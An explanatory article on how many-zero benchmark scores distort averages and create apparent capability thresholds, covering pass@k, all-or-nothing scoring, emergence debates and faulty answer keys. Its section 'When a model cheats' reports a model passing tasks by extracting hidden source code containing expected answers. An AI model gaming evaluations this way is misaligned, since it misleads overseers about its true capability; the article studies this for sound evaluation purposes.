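# Benchmark scores with many zeros: how they distort averages and create false capability thresholds

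## What a benchmark score near zero is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring an AI model's output. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, and AI companies also use them to help judge whether a model has become dangerous. The main score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. On a hard benchmark, that score can stay at or near zero through several generations of models because most attempts fail outright.

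In an early example, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that GPT-3 scored 0% on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Codex, a GPT model they had trained further on public code, scored 28.8%. GPT-3 might have scored 0% because it could not program at all, because it produced a working function only once in ten thousand tries, or because its functions were nearly right but failed on one detail every time. We can't tell which without knowing how the score was produced.

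### Tasks, attempts and success probabilities

A *task* is one problem in a benchmark. An *attempt* is one run of a model on one task, and unless stated otherwise it ends in a pass (1) or a fail (0). Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A model's *success probability* on a task is the unknown chance that it passes on one attempt under stated conditions.

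A model's probability of solving a problem is defined for a particular set of conditions. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in several languages, defines it for one model, one problem, one prompt language and one fixed way of sampling the answer. Translating the problem may change the probability, as may changing the time limit or the set of tools.

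The multilingual study estimated the success probability for each problem by drawing five answers and taking the share that were correct. This estimate is right on average, but it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. A problem with a true success probability of 0.05 would get an estimate of 0 about 77% of the time.

Real tasks on a single benchmark can differ greatly in difficulty. Chen and colleagues estimated that one answer from their largest Codex model had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of passing on three HumanEval problems. The hardest involves undoing a cyclic scrambling of a string. The model fails 199 in 200 attempts at that task, and a run of 200 attempts would contain no passes about 37% of the time.

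In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026), a benchmark has m tasks with success probabilities p₁ to pₘ. The model attempts each task n times, and c₁ to cₘ are the numbers of passes. The *pass rate* is the share of all attempts that pass, and it estimates the average of the m success probabilities. That average describes these m tasks, and Ye treats separately the question of whether it carries over to other tasks of the same kind.

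Two models can have the same expected benchmark score but very different chances of solving each task. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, one model might have a 2% chance of solving each task, while another always solves two tasks and never solves the other 98. With one attempt per task, both have an expected score of 2%.

The *floor* of an evaluation is the lowest score it can record, where models of different ability look the same. Its *resolution* is the smallest difference in success probability that it can detect. Suppose one model passes each of 100 tasks with probability 0.002 and its successor with probability 0.006. The successor is three times as likely to pass each task, but with a single attempt per task, the older model scores 0% in 82% of evaluations and the newer one in 55%. Often both models score 0%, so their scores don't show the improvement.

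### How an attempt becomes a 0 or a 1

Most tasks have parts, and a model can get some of them right. The scoring rule settles what happens to that partial success.

The strictest common rule is *exact match*, which gives 1 if the whole answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, used a slightly relaxed version that ignored punctuation and articles and accepted a match with any of several references. It also used F1, which measures word overlap. If the answer is *monsoon trough* and the only reference is *movement of the monsoon trough*, exact match gives 0. F1 gives about 0.67, because both words of the answer are in the reference and make up half of its four counted words. F1 is a form of *partial credit*, which scores how much of a task was done instead of pass or fail. Even human answers on *SQuAD* scored only 77.0% by exact match,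 compared with 86.8% by F1, mostly because of inessential phrases like *movement of the*.

Programming benchmarks usually run unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what a function returns. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a program must pass all of them. If a problem has eight tests, a program that passes seven scores 0, the same as one that passes none. An older benchmark, APPS, reported both the share of problems fully solved and the share of unit tests passed. According to Chen and colleagues, who introduced HumanEval, APPS included the second measure only because scores on the first were so low, and they chose not to use it.

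The rule can be even stricter for agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), models play customer-service staff for a simulated customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to hear how much money two different options would save. To pass, the agent must leave the shop's database identical to the reference version and include both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, in its replies. The score is the product of these two checks, so an agent that processes the return perfectly but leaves out one amount gets 0. All-or-nothing rules produce so many zeros because each added requirement is another way to fail. A pass can also be misleading, because, as Yao and colleagues point out, an agent may produce the right database without asking for the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy requires.

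### Several attempts at the same task

When a model attempts each task several times, there is more than one sensible way to summarize the results. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes, averaged over tasks. It suits work in which someone can easily check the answers and keep a correct one. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. *Pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k attempts pass, also averaged over tasks. It suits work such as customer service, where the model needs to succeed for every caller.

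For a single task with success probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k. Both equal p when k = 1, but when p = 0.2 and k = 3, pass@k is 0.488 and pass^k is 0.008.

The gap between pass^1 and pass^8 also reflects how the tasks differ. On the retail half of *τ-bench*, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If the model had a 61% chance of success on every task, pass^8 would be about 2%. So there must be some tasks that it nearly always gets right and others that it usually gets wrong.

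*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a more recent benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, reports both metrics from the same three attempts at each task. On one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312, so it solved 26 tasks at least once and 15 every time. On another group of 18 tasks, it failed all 54 attempts, so both metrics were 0.000 and switching between them would not raise the score.

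Estimating pass@k takes a little care. One could run exactly k attempts per task and see whether any passes, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counted the c passes, and computed for each task

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of possible k-sized samples that contain no pass. With n = 5, c = 1 and k = 3 there are ten possible samples, four of them leave out the single pass, and the estimate is 0.6. The matching estimate for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which is 0 here because one pass cannot fill three places.

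Chen and colleagues warn that putting the observed pass rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k, instead of counting, gives a biased estimate. In this example, the shortcut gives 0.488. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it, and the result is too low on average.

Both counting formulas assume that the attempts are interchangeable, which can be false for agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that the assumption holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. For example, if an agent cancels an order in a shared database, its next attempt faces a different task unless someone resets the database first.

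When c is 0, the fraction's numerator and denominator are equal, so the pass@k estimate is exactly 0 for any n and any k up to n. The HumanEval task with success probability 0.005 has a true pass@100 of about 39%, but an evaluator who makes 200 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no passes and estimating 0%. With one pass, the estimate would be 50%. The estimator is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many repeated evaluations is correct, but the estimate from a single evaluation can still be far from the true value.

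### Three meanings of "threshold"

Discussions of low scores use the word "threshold" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

**A cut-off inside a metric**, such as "all unit tests must pass", turns a partial result into a pass or a fail. The benchmark's designer chooses the cut-off and could have chosen a different one.

**A breakpoint** is a model size, training budget or date at which a score curve is claimed to change abruptly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) describe such a change in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, where performance is "near-random until a certain critical threshold of scale is reached". On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters.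 Google's LaMDA models rose on the same test at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters, roughly five times as high on both measures. Wei and colleagues say that the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability. They also say that exact-match scoring may make gradual gains look sudden, but they consider this an incomplete explanation.

**A safety threshold** is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine of them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the company's first to meet the "Critical"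 threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

OpenAI describes that level in words, as a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The description includes no pass rate, so somebody has to decide which scores on which tests count as evidence for it. Most of the policies that METR compared leave more of that decision to judgement than those of xAI and Magic, which rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. The wording could also change, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework that contains its thresholds, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

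A cut-off can create an apparent breakpoint where there is no real one, and this can alarm people into thinking that a model has crossed a safety threshold. Even a real breakpoint doesn't necessarily mean that it has.

### Many zeros and too many zeros

*Zero inflation* means that scores contain more zeros than a stated statistical model predicts, so calling a score sheet full of zeros "zero-inflated" means nothing until someone names the model. Biologists learned this in a long dispute over measurements of gene activity in single cells, where up to 90% of the values can be zero. *Statistics or biology* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the dispute and concluded that the prevalence of zeros does not decide whether to use a zero-inflated model. For one major type of measurement, ordinary count distributions already predicted the zeros.

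Benchmark scores behave the same way. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, passes 20 of the 1,000 attempts, and leaves 91 tasks without a single pass. If every task had the same success probability of 0.02, about 82 would have no passes, so 91 would suggest inflation. But tasks differ in difficulty. Goedhart, van der Voet and colleagues (2014), in *A statistical simulation model for field testing of non-target organisms*, describe the beta-binomial model, a standard way to allow for such differences by letting the success probability vary from unit to unit. With an average of 0.02 and enough variation (a beta distribution with parameters 0.06 and 2.94), this model predicts about 91 tasks without a pass, so the observed zeros are no longer evidence of inflation. With only one attempt per task, the data could not distinguish between these explanations, because every statistical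 model with an average of 0.02 predicts 98 zeros.

*Modeling Count Outcomes from HIV Risk Reduction Interventions* describes the usual zero-inflated model as a mixture of one process that always gives zero and another that sometimes does. On a benchmark, a *structural zero* is a failure on a task that can't be solved under the given set-up in any number of attempts, for example because the answer key is wrong. A *sampling zero* is a failure on a task whose success probability is above zero. Both are recorded as the same score. In the beta-binomial account of the 91 unsolved tasks, all the zeros are sampling zeros.

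### Model A and Model B

No real evaluation provides known success probabilities, so this example uses two invented models, whose probabilities are known, and a benchmark of 100 tasks.

| | Tasks never solved | Tasks sometimes solved | Success probability on those | Average over all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| Model B | 88 | 12 | 0.6 | 7.2% |

Model A's average is 10 × 0.2 / 100, or 2%, and Model B's is 12 × 0.6 / 100, or 7.2%. These are averages of the true success probabilities, which the observed pass rates would approach as the number of attempts grew. "Never solved" here means a success probability of exactly 0, so failures on those tasks are structural zeros and failures on the others are sampling zeros. Both percentages are plain averages over all 100 tasks, and other ways of averaging give a different gap between the two models.

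## How all-or-nothing scoring makes a steady gain look like a jump

Suppose that an answer needs L steps, such as the digits of a sum or the actions in a software task, and that a model gets each step right with probability q, whatever happened on the other steps. Under exact match one wrong step fails the whole answer, so the model passes with probability q × q × … × q, or q^L. For answers of 20 steps, this gives:

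| Step accuracy q | Average wrong steps per answer | Success probability q^20 | Chance of no pass on 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% | 92% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% | under 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% | practically 0 |

The rows could be five successive models, each making one attempt at each of 100 tasks. From the first model to the second, the error per step falls by a third, from 0.30 to 0.20, but the first has a 92% chance of passing no tasks and the second still has a 31% chance. The next three score around 12%, 36% and 82%. The number of mistakes per answer falls with each model, but someone who saw only the scores would probably say that the first two couldn't do the tasks and that the ability appeared with the third.

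Raising q from 0.70 to 0.71 adds about 0.03 percentage points to the expected score, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 15 points. The relative gains are larger at low q. The success probability grows 14-fold between q = 0.70 and q = 0.80, but less than 7-fold between 0.90 and 0.99. A test of 100 tasks can hardly detect the largest proportional improvement in the table.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the same formula and adds an upper bound. If an answer has N independent steps and each fails with probability ε, the success probability is at most e^(−εN), where εN is the average number of wrong steps per answer. The success probability is therefore at most 37% when answers average one wrong step, and at most 1.8% when they average four.

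### Where the false threshold appears

With one attempt per task, the smallest score above zero on a benchmark of m tasks is 1/m. The expected number of passes reaches one when q^L = 1/m, or at a per-step accuracy of q = m^(−1/L). For 20-step answers, this boundary is 0.79 with 100 tasks and 0.63 with 10,000. With 100 tasks, it is 0.40 for five-step answers and 0.95 for hundred-step answers. Nothing special happens inside the model at any of these values. The boundary is also not sharp, because a model exactly on it still has about a 37% chance of passing no tasks.

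The same calculation works for model size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, assume for illustration that a model's loss per step, −ln q, falls smoothly as a power of its size. Suppose it halves with every tenfold increase in size, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The success probability on 20-step answers then rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14% and 37%. The expected number of passes reaches one at a loss of 0.23 on a test with 100 tasks and at 0.46 on a test with 10,000. Since the second loss is twice the first, the "threshold" appears at a model one tenth the size on the larger test. Its location therefore depends partly on the number of tasks in the test.

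Real benchmarks usually mix short and long tasks, which makes the jump less abrupt. If half the tasks take 5 steps and half take 35, the average is still 20 steps, but the expected scores of the five models in the table become 8%, 16%, 31%, 47% and 83%. Early progress shows up on the short tasks. False thresholds are sharpest when a benchmark's tasks are all long and about equally hard.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

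GPT-3's jump at 13 billion parameters was on short arithmetic problems. Wei and colleagues place the jump for four- and five-digit addition and subtraction at 175 billion. The formula predicts this order because a longer answer needs a higher q for the same score, although each digit may also be harder to get right in longer problems. The GPT-3 family had no model between these two sizes, which differ thirteenfold, so the rise on the longer problems could have begun anywhere between them.

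Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring was responsible for the jump. They had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two 2-digit numbers and add two 4-digit numbers. They scored the same answers by exact match and by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a language model writes one at a time) one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. Exact match produced the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. The models improved smoothly with size when scored by token edit distance, which corresponds roughly to the count of wrong steps in the table above. That count falls in proportion to the error per step.

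This design is convincing because it scored the same answers in different ways. But it included only four models, so even a gentle curve through their scores is weak evidence about what happens between them.

Schaeffer and colleagues then kept exact-match scoring but generated more test problems. With the larger test, every model, including the smallest, scored above chance on both kinds of problem. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, which is what q^L implies. At least some of the small models' earlier zeros were therefore sampling zeros.

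"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" takes its third line of evidence from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, the abilities appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the cases. That share is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if BIG-Bench scores most of its tasks with those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

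Multiple-choice grade also differs from q^L because it involves no chain of steps. The score is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the correct option's probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the LaMDA models with it, the jumps they had identified under multiple-choice grade disappeared.

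Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. A family of networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually with size, but the curve turned sharply upwards when the researchers gave credit only for getting every image in a short sequence right. A strict metric can therefore create a jump by itself, though it may not explain every jump in the literature. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages.

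Wei and colleagues had already found part of this. They compared the scores of LaMDA models on six "emergent" BIG-Bench tasks with *cross-entropy loss*, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. Up to about 27 billion parameters, the scores stayed close to random, but the loss fell on all six tasks, so the smaller models were getting better. This fits the formula, because the logarithm of q^L is L × log q, which rises steadily even while q^L itself is too small to see.

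The two groups therefore agree that small models were improving while their scores stayed near the floor, but disagree about how much of the jumps this explains. Wei and colleagues point out that some jumps remained when they switched to metrics with partial credit, and that they could not predict from the loss at what model size the scores would rise.

### When the steps are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes independent errors and a constant error rate, and that real answers have neither. A weaker version doesn't need these assumptions. The chance that a whole answer is correct equals the product of the chances of getting each step right *given that every earlier step was right*. Even if those chances vary from step to step, their product is still usually small for a long answer.

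However, average step accuracy is not a reliable substitute for q. A model that errs independently on 10% of its steps gets 12% of 20-step answers fully right. A model that has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step, and gets every step wrong after that, also gets about 90% of its steps right on average. But it gets 82% of answers fully right, because its mistakes are concentrated in the other 18%.

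In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a long task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of its runs to contain a mistake.

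One reason is that accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that it contained either no errors or a chosen proportion of them. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, though models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. All the models, including the largest, did worse as the record contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show it.

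Self-conditioning begins only after a model's first mistake. If the model can't correct that mistake, its all-or-nothing score is already 0, so self-conditioning can lower partial credit but can't explain a fall in exact match. The relevant figure for exact match is the model's accuracy when it has made no earlier mistakes.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models acting as agents. One model, Qwen3 30B, passed 75.8% of short tasks. At the same success rate per step, it should pass about 33% of tasks with four times as many steps, but it passed only 22.2% of the long tasks. The paper suggests that agents tend to persist in an error once they have made it. That would explain the gap only if agents often recovered from their mistakes on short tasks. Otherwise, either the risk of a first mistake must grow with length, or the long tasks must have harder steps. On average, though,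 the ten models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts. They passed 76.3% of short tasks, which suggests about 34% at four times the length, but they passed 50.5%. Averaging over unlike models can explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

Results are similarly mixed for the nine mostly small or older models in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), which compared three shapes for the decline in success with task length: geometric (as in q^L), a straight line, and a sudden cliff. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but the best of three curves can still fit poorly. In the task closest to real agent work, the model had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links, so a constant risk of failure per link would give about 76% with 16. The actual rate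 was 13%. The reported rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs for each, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise.

Other papers give reasons to expect success to fall more slowly than the formula predicts. Arbuzov (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argues that most tokens in a long text hardly matter and that correctness depends on a few decision points. The L in the formula would then be the number of those points, which could stay almost constant as the text gets longer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) raises a similar doubt about whether the formula fits a set of mathematical programming problems, because they often reward one good insight more than a long error-free derivation. However, it finds that real models' results are close to the exponential curve.

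Plots of success against task length can't show whether agents fail at a constant rate during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that they do, with the same chance of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of success is then q^L, with minutes as the steps. According to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

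Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve without any such fall. If q is 0.99 on half the tasks and 0.80 on the other half, and never changes within a task, the overall success rate is 41% at 20 steps and 33% at 40. With a single constant q, it would have fallen from 41% to 17%. The curve flattens because nearly all the passes on long tasks come from the easy half.

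Repeated attempts at the same task can help to separate the two explanations. Zhao used this approach on METR's public data, and the results for five leading models suggested that the failure rate rises during a task. But this interpretation depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and in a newer release of the data it also depends on how the human completion times were determined.

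Models can also correct their mistakes, which the simple formula ignores. If a model gets 90% of steps right and repairs half of its errors before they do any harm, its effective step accuracy is 0.95 and it passes 36% of 20-step answers instead of 12%. If it repairs nine in ten errors, it passes 82%. A model could therefore go from a low score to a high one just by getting better at checking its work, and an evaluator who tracked only first-try step accuracy would not expect the increase.

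### When only the whole answer counts

Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* defends exact match mainly on the grounds that it often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks partial credit for it would be arbitrary and not very useful. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* presents the case for partial credit with a similar example, in which 376 seems a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34.

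All-or-nothing scoring and edit distance can both be right because they measure different things. If a company can use a 20-step procedure only when every step is correct, a model that gets each step right with probability q = 0.70 is useless to it, and a model with q = 0.99 is valuable. Edit distance would hide this real jump in usefulness. But the jump doesn't show that the underlying skill changed abruptly, or that nobody could have predicted it.

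The same arithmetic can make progress look too slow. For a constant q, Sinha and colleagues calculate that a model completes tasks of up to about ln(0.5)/ln(q) steps at least half the time. An improvement in q from 0.99 to 0.995 looks small on a test of single steps, but it doubles that length from about 69 steps to about 138. When they asked models to add up a whole list in one go, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to roughly one mistake in 9,800 steps and one in 540, so both models would get nearly full marks on a short test.

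Wei accepts that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the jump, but he had seen no substantial evidence of this for exact match or multiple-choice scores. Prediction is easy for the invented 20-step tasks, because an evaluator who measures q = 0.70 and then q = 0.80 can work out that q = 0.90 will bring a score of about 12%. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) explains that real tasks are harder because many of them, especially those that require reasoning, can't be broken into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved them. Without the parts there is no q to measure, so the rise in the score can still come as a surprise even if every part improved steadily.

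## Finding out why the zeros are zero

The calculations so far have assumed that an attempt fails because the model got something wrong. But the answer key may be wrong, the grader may reject good answers, or the model may have refused, lost a tool or run out of time. All of these failures enter the results as 0, so an evaluator has to sort them before doing any statistics. It makes sense to begin with the task itself:

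1. Check that the reference answer is right and that no other answer is equally defensible.
2. Run a known correct solution through the grader, then a second one that someone wrote independently.
3. Read the logs of failed attempts and separate refusals, format errors, tool failures and exhausted budgets.
4. Add attempts, to see which of the remaining tasks the model can sometimes solve.

The order matters because a hundred extra attempts at a problem with a wrong answer key are a waste of money.

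### Wrong answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. To answer one of these, about how long a material lasts under repeated stress, a model must assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer is based on 10⁷, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it gets 0 however good its reasoning is.

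Yeadon and colleagues kept 79 questions for their main study, after correcting the answers to 14 of them. A model that answered all 79 correctly would have scored only 82% with the old answer key. The error rate may differ in other subjects, since the reviewers checked only multi-step physics problems without images.

Errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated at the first release that 7% had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that the full review had found errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Scores rose across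 the board, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied.

The correction undermines an earlier conclusion about what models could not do. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025), by Epoch AI, reported that 57% of 290 problems had been solved by at least one model. Epoch AI guessed that endless repeated attempts would raise this to 70% at most. It allowed 10% for faulty problems, which it considered conservative, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach. With errors in 42% of the problems, many of that 20% may have been faulty. The published totals don't show how many of the faulty problems were unsolved, so a larger allowance for faulty problems would not fix the estimate.

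### Graders that reject correct answers

Running a known solution through the grader catches crashes, type errors and keys in the wrong format, but not a grader that accepts only that solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from public Python projects, each with the original human-written fix and a set of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%).

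In 49 of these problems, the tests required a specific implementation detail. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the problem description. The original fix introduced that name, so it passes, but an equally good fix with a different function name fails. To find this fault, an evaluator needs a second solution written by someone who has seen only the description. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description, and the other 7 had various faults.

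The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full 500. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best models at the time scored 80.9%, so faulty problems may have accounted for most of the apparent room for improvement.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI takes this as a sign of contamination, meaning that the model had seen benchmark material in training. A model that can recall the answer may therefore pass a problem that seems impossible to solve from the description alone, which raises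 its score without any gain in programming ability.

Switching benchmarks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but NeuronFeed, a news site, reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

### Reading the logs

A log records what a model received, what it did and how the grader judged it. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used logs to check the 50 airline tasks of *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and that more capable agents failed relatively more often. The second sign is especially useful because better agents should do better on a task that is merely hard, but may do worse if the answer key contradicts the instructions they are following.

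For each failed run, they asked whether the agent had obeyed the written policy and done what the customer reasonably wanted. If it had, they looked for a fault in the task, such as an answer key that conflicts with the policy or the database, or instructions with several reasonable readings. They attributed the failure to the benchmark only when such a fault best explained it.

They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight ambiguous instructions, and eight database or grading errors. When they excluded these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so nearly all of them acted as zeros on this strict measure. But because they checked only failed runs, they couldn't find faults that let bad work pass, and the corrected average could still be too high.

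Reading thousands of logs by hand is slow, so Kirgis and colleagues also had two language models apply the same procedure. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but wrongly flagged 12 others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged 9. The models are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but a person still has to decide which tasks are faulty. People also disagree with each other. A separate review by researchers at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25.

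The logs also show why models fail tasks that have no faults. Kirgis and colleagues collected several cases:

- **Refusals.** The UK AI Security Institute found that it had underestimated models on a cybersecurity evaluation because some abruptly ended the task and others quietly stopped engaging with it.
- **Format and precision.** The CORE-Bench benchmark accepted too narrow a range for numerical answers, which led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy.
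- **Tools.** Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, improved performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.
- **Budgets.** In another set of cybersecurity tests, performance kept rising with the number of tokens allowed, up to 50 million.

An evaluator can rescore stored answers after a format error and repeat the run after a tool failure. Refusals are harder to handle because the right treatment depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A refusal is a failure if the evaluation measures how well the model serves a customer who wants the work done. But it is almost no evidence of what the model could do if an attacker got round its safeguards, so counting it as an ordinary failure in that assessment makes the model look safer than it is.

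Evaluators have to make a similar decision about token budgets. On FrontierMath, a model that runs out of tokens before submitting an answer gets the same 0 as one that submits a wrong answer. GPT-5 scored 25% with a limit of 100,000 tokens, which it exceeded on 3% of problems. With ten times the limit, it never ran out and scored 29%. Solving all of the problems it had run out on would have added only three points, so some of the four-point gain probably came from ordinary variation between runs. An evaluator who reports only the first score should state the 100,000-token limit.

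### When a model cheats

Some attempts have no obviously correct score. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts. It passes 40 and fails 40 without cheating, and passes the other 20 by cheating. The pass rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those 20 attempts, and 60% if they count as passes.

The effect was much larger when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

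| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, by this method, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The way cheating was scored therefore determined whether the newest model looked ordinary or far ahead of its competitors.

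Each treatment relies on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the data. Counting cheating as failure gives no credit for tasks the model might have completed honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the hidden answer as the same as doing the work. Discarding the attempts is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could solve honestly and tasks it couldn't. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which explains why the interval is so wide.

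METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the estimate could change even if the model's ability stayed the same.

### Adding attempts

Once broken tasks and avoidable failures have been fixed, more attempts can show which of the remaining tasks a model sometimes solves. Before FrontierMath was corrected, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on it 32 times. Each run solved 29% of the problems on average, and the 32 runs together solved 46%, so at least 17% of the problems had sampling zeros in a typical run. The gains shrank with more runs, and the last 16 added only four problems to the 130 already solved.

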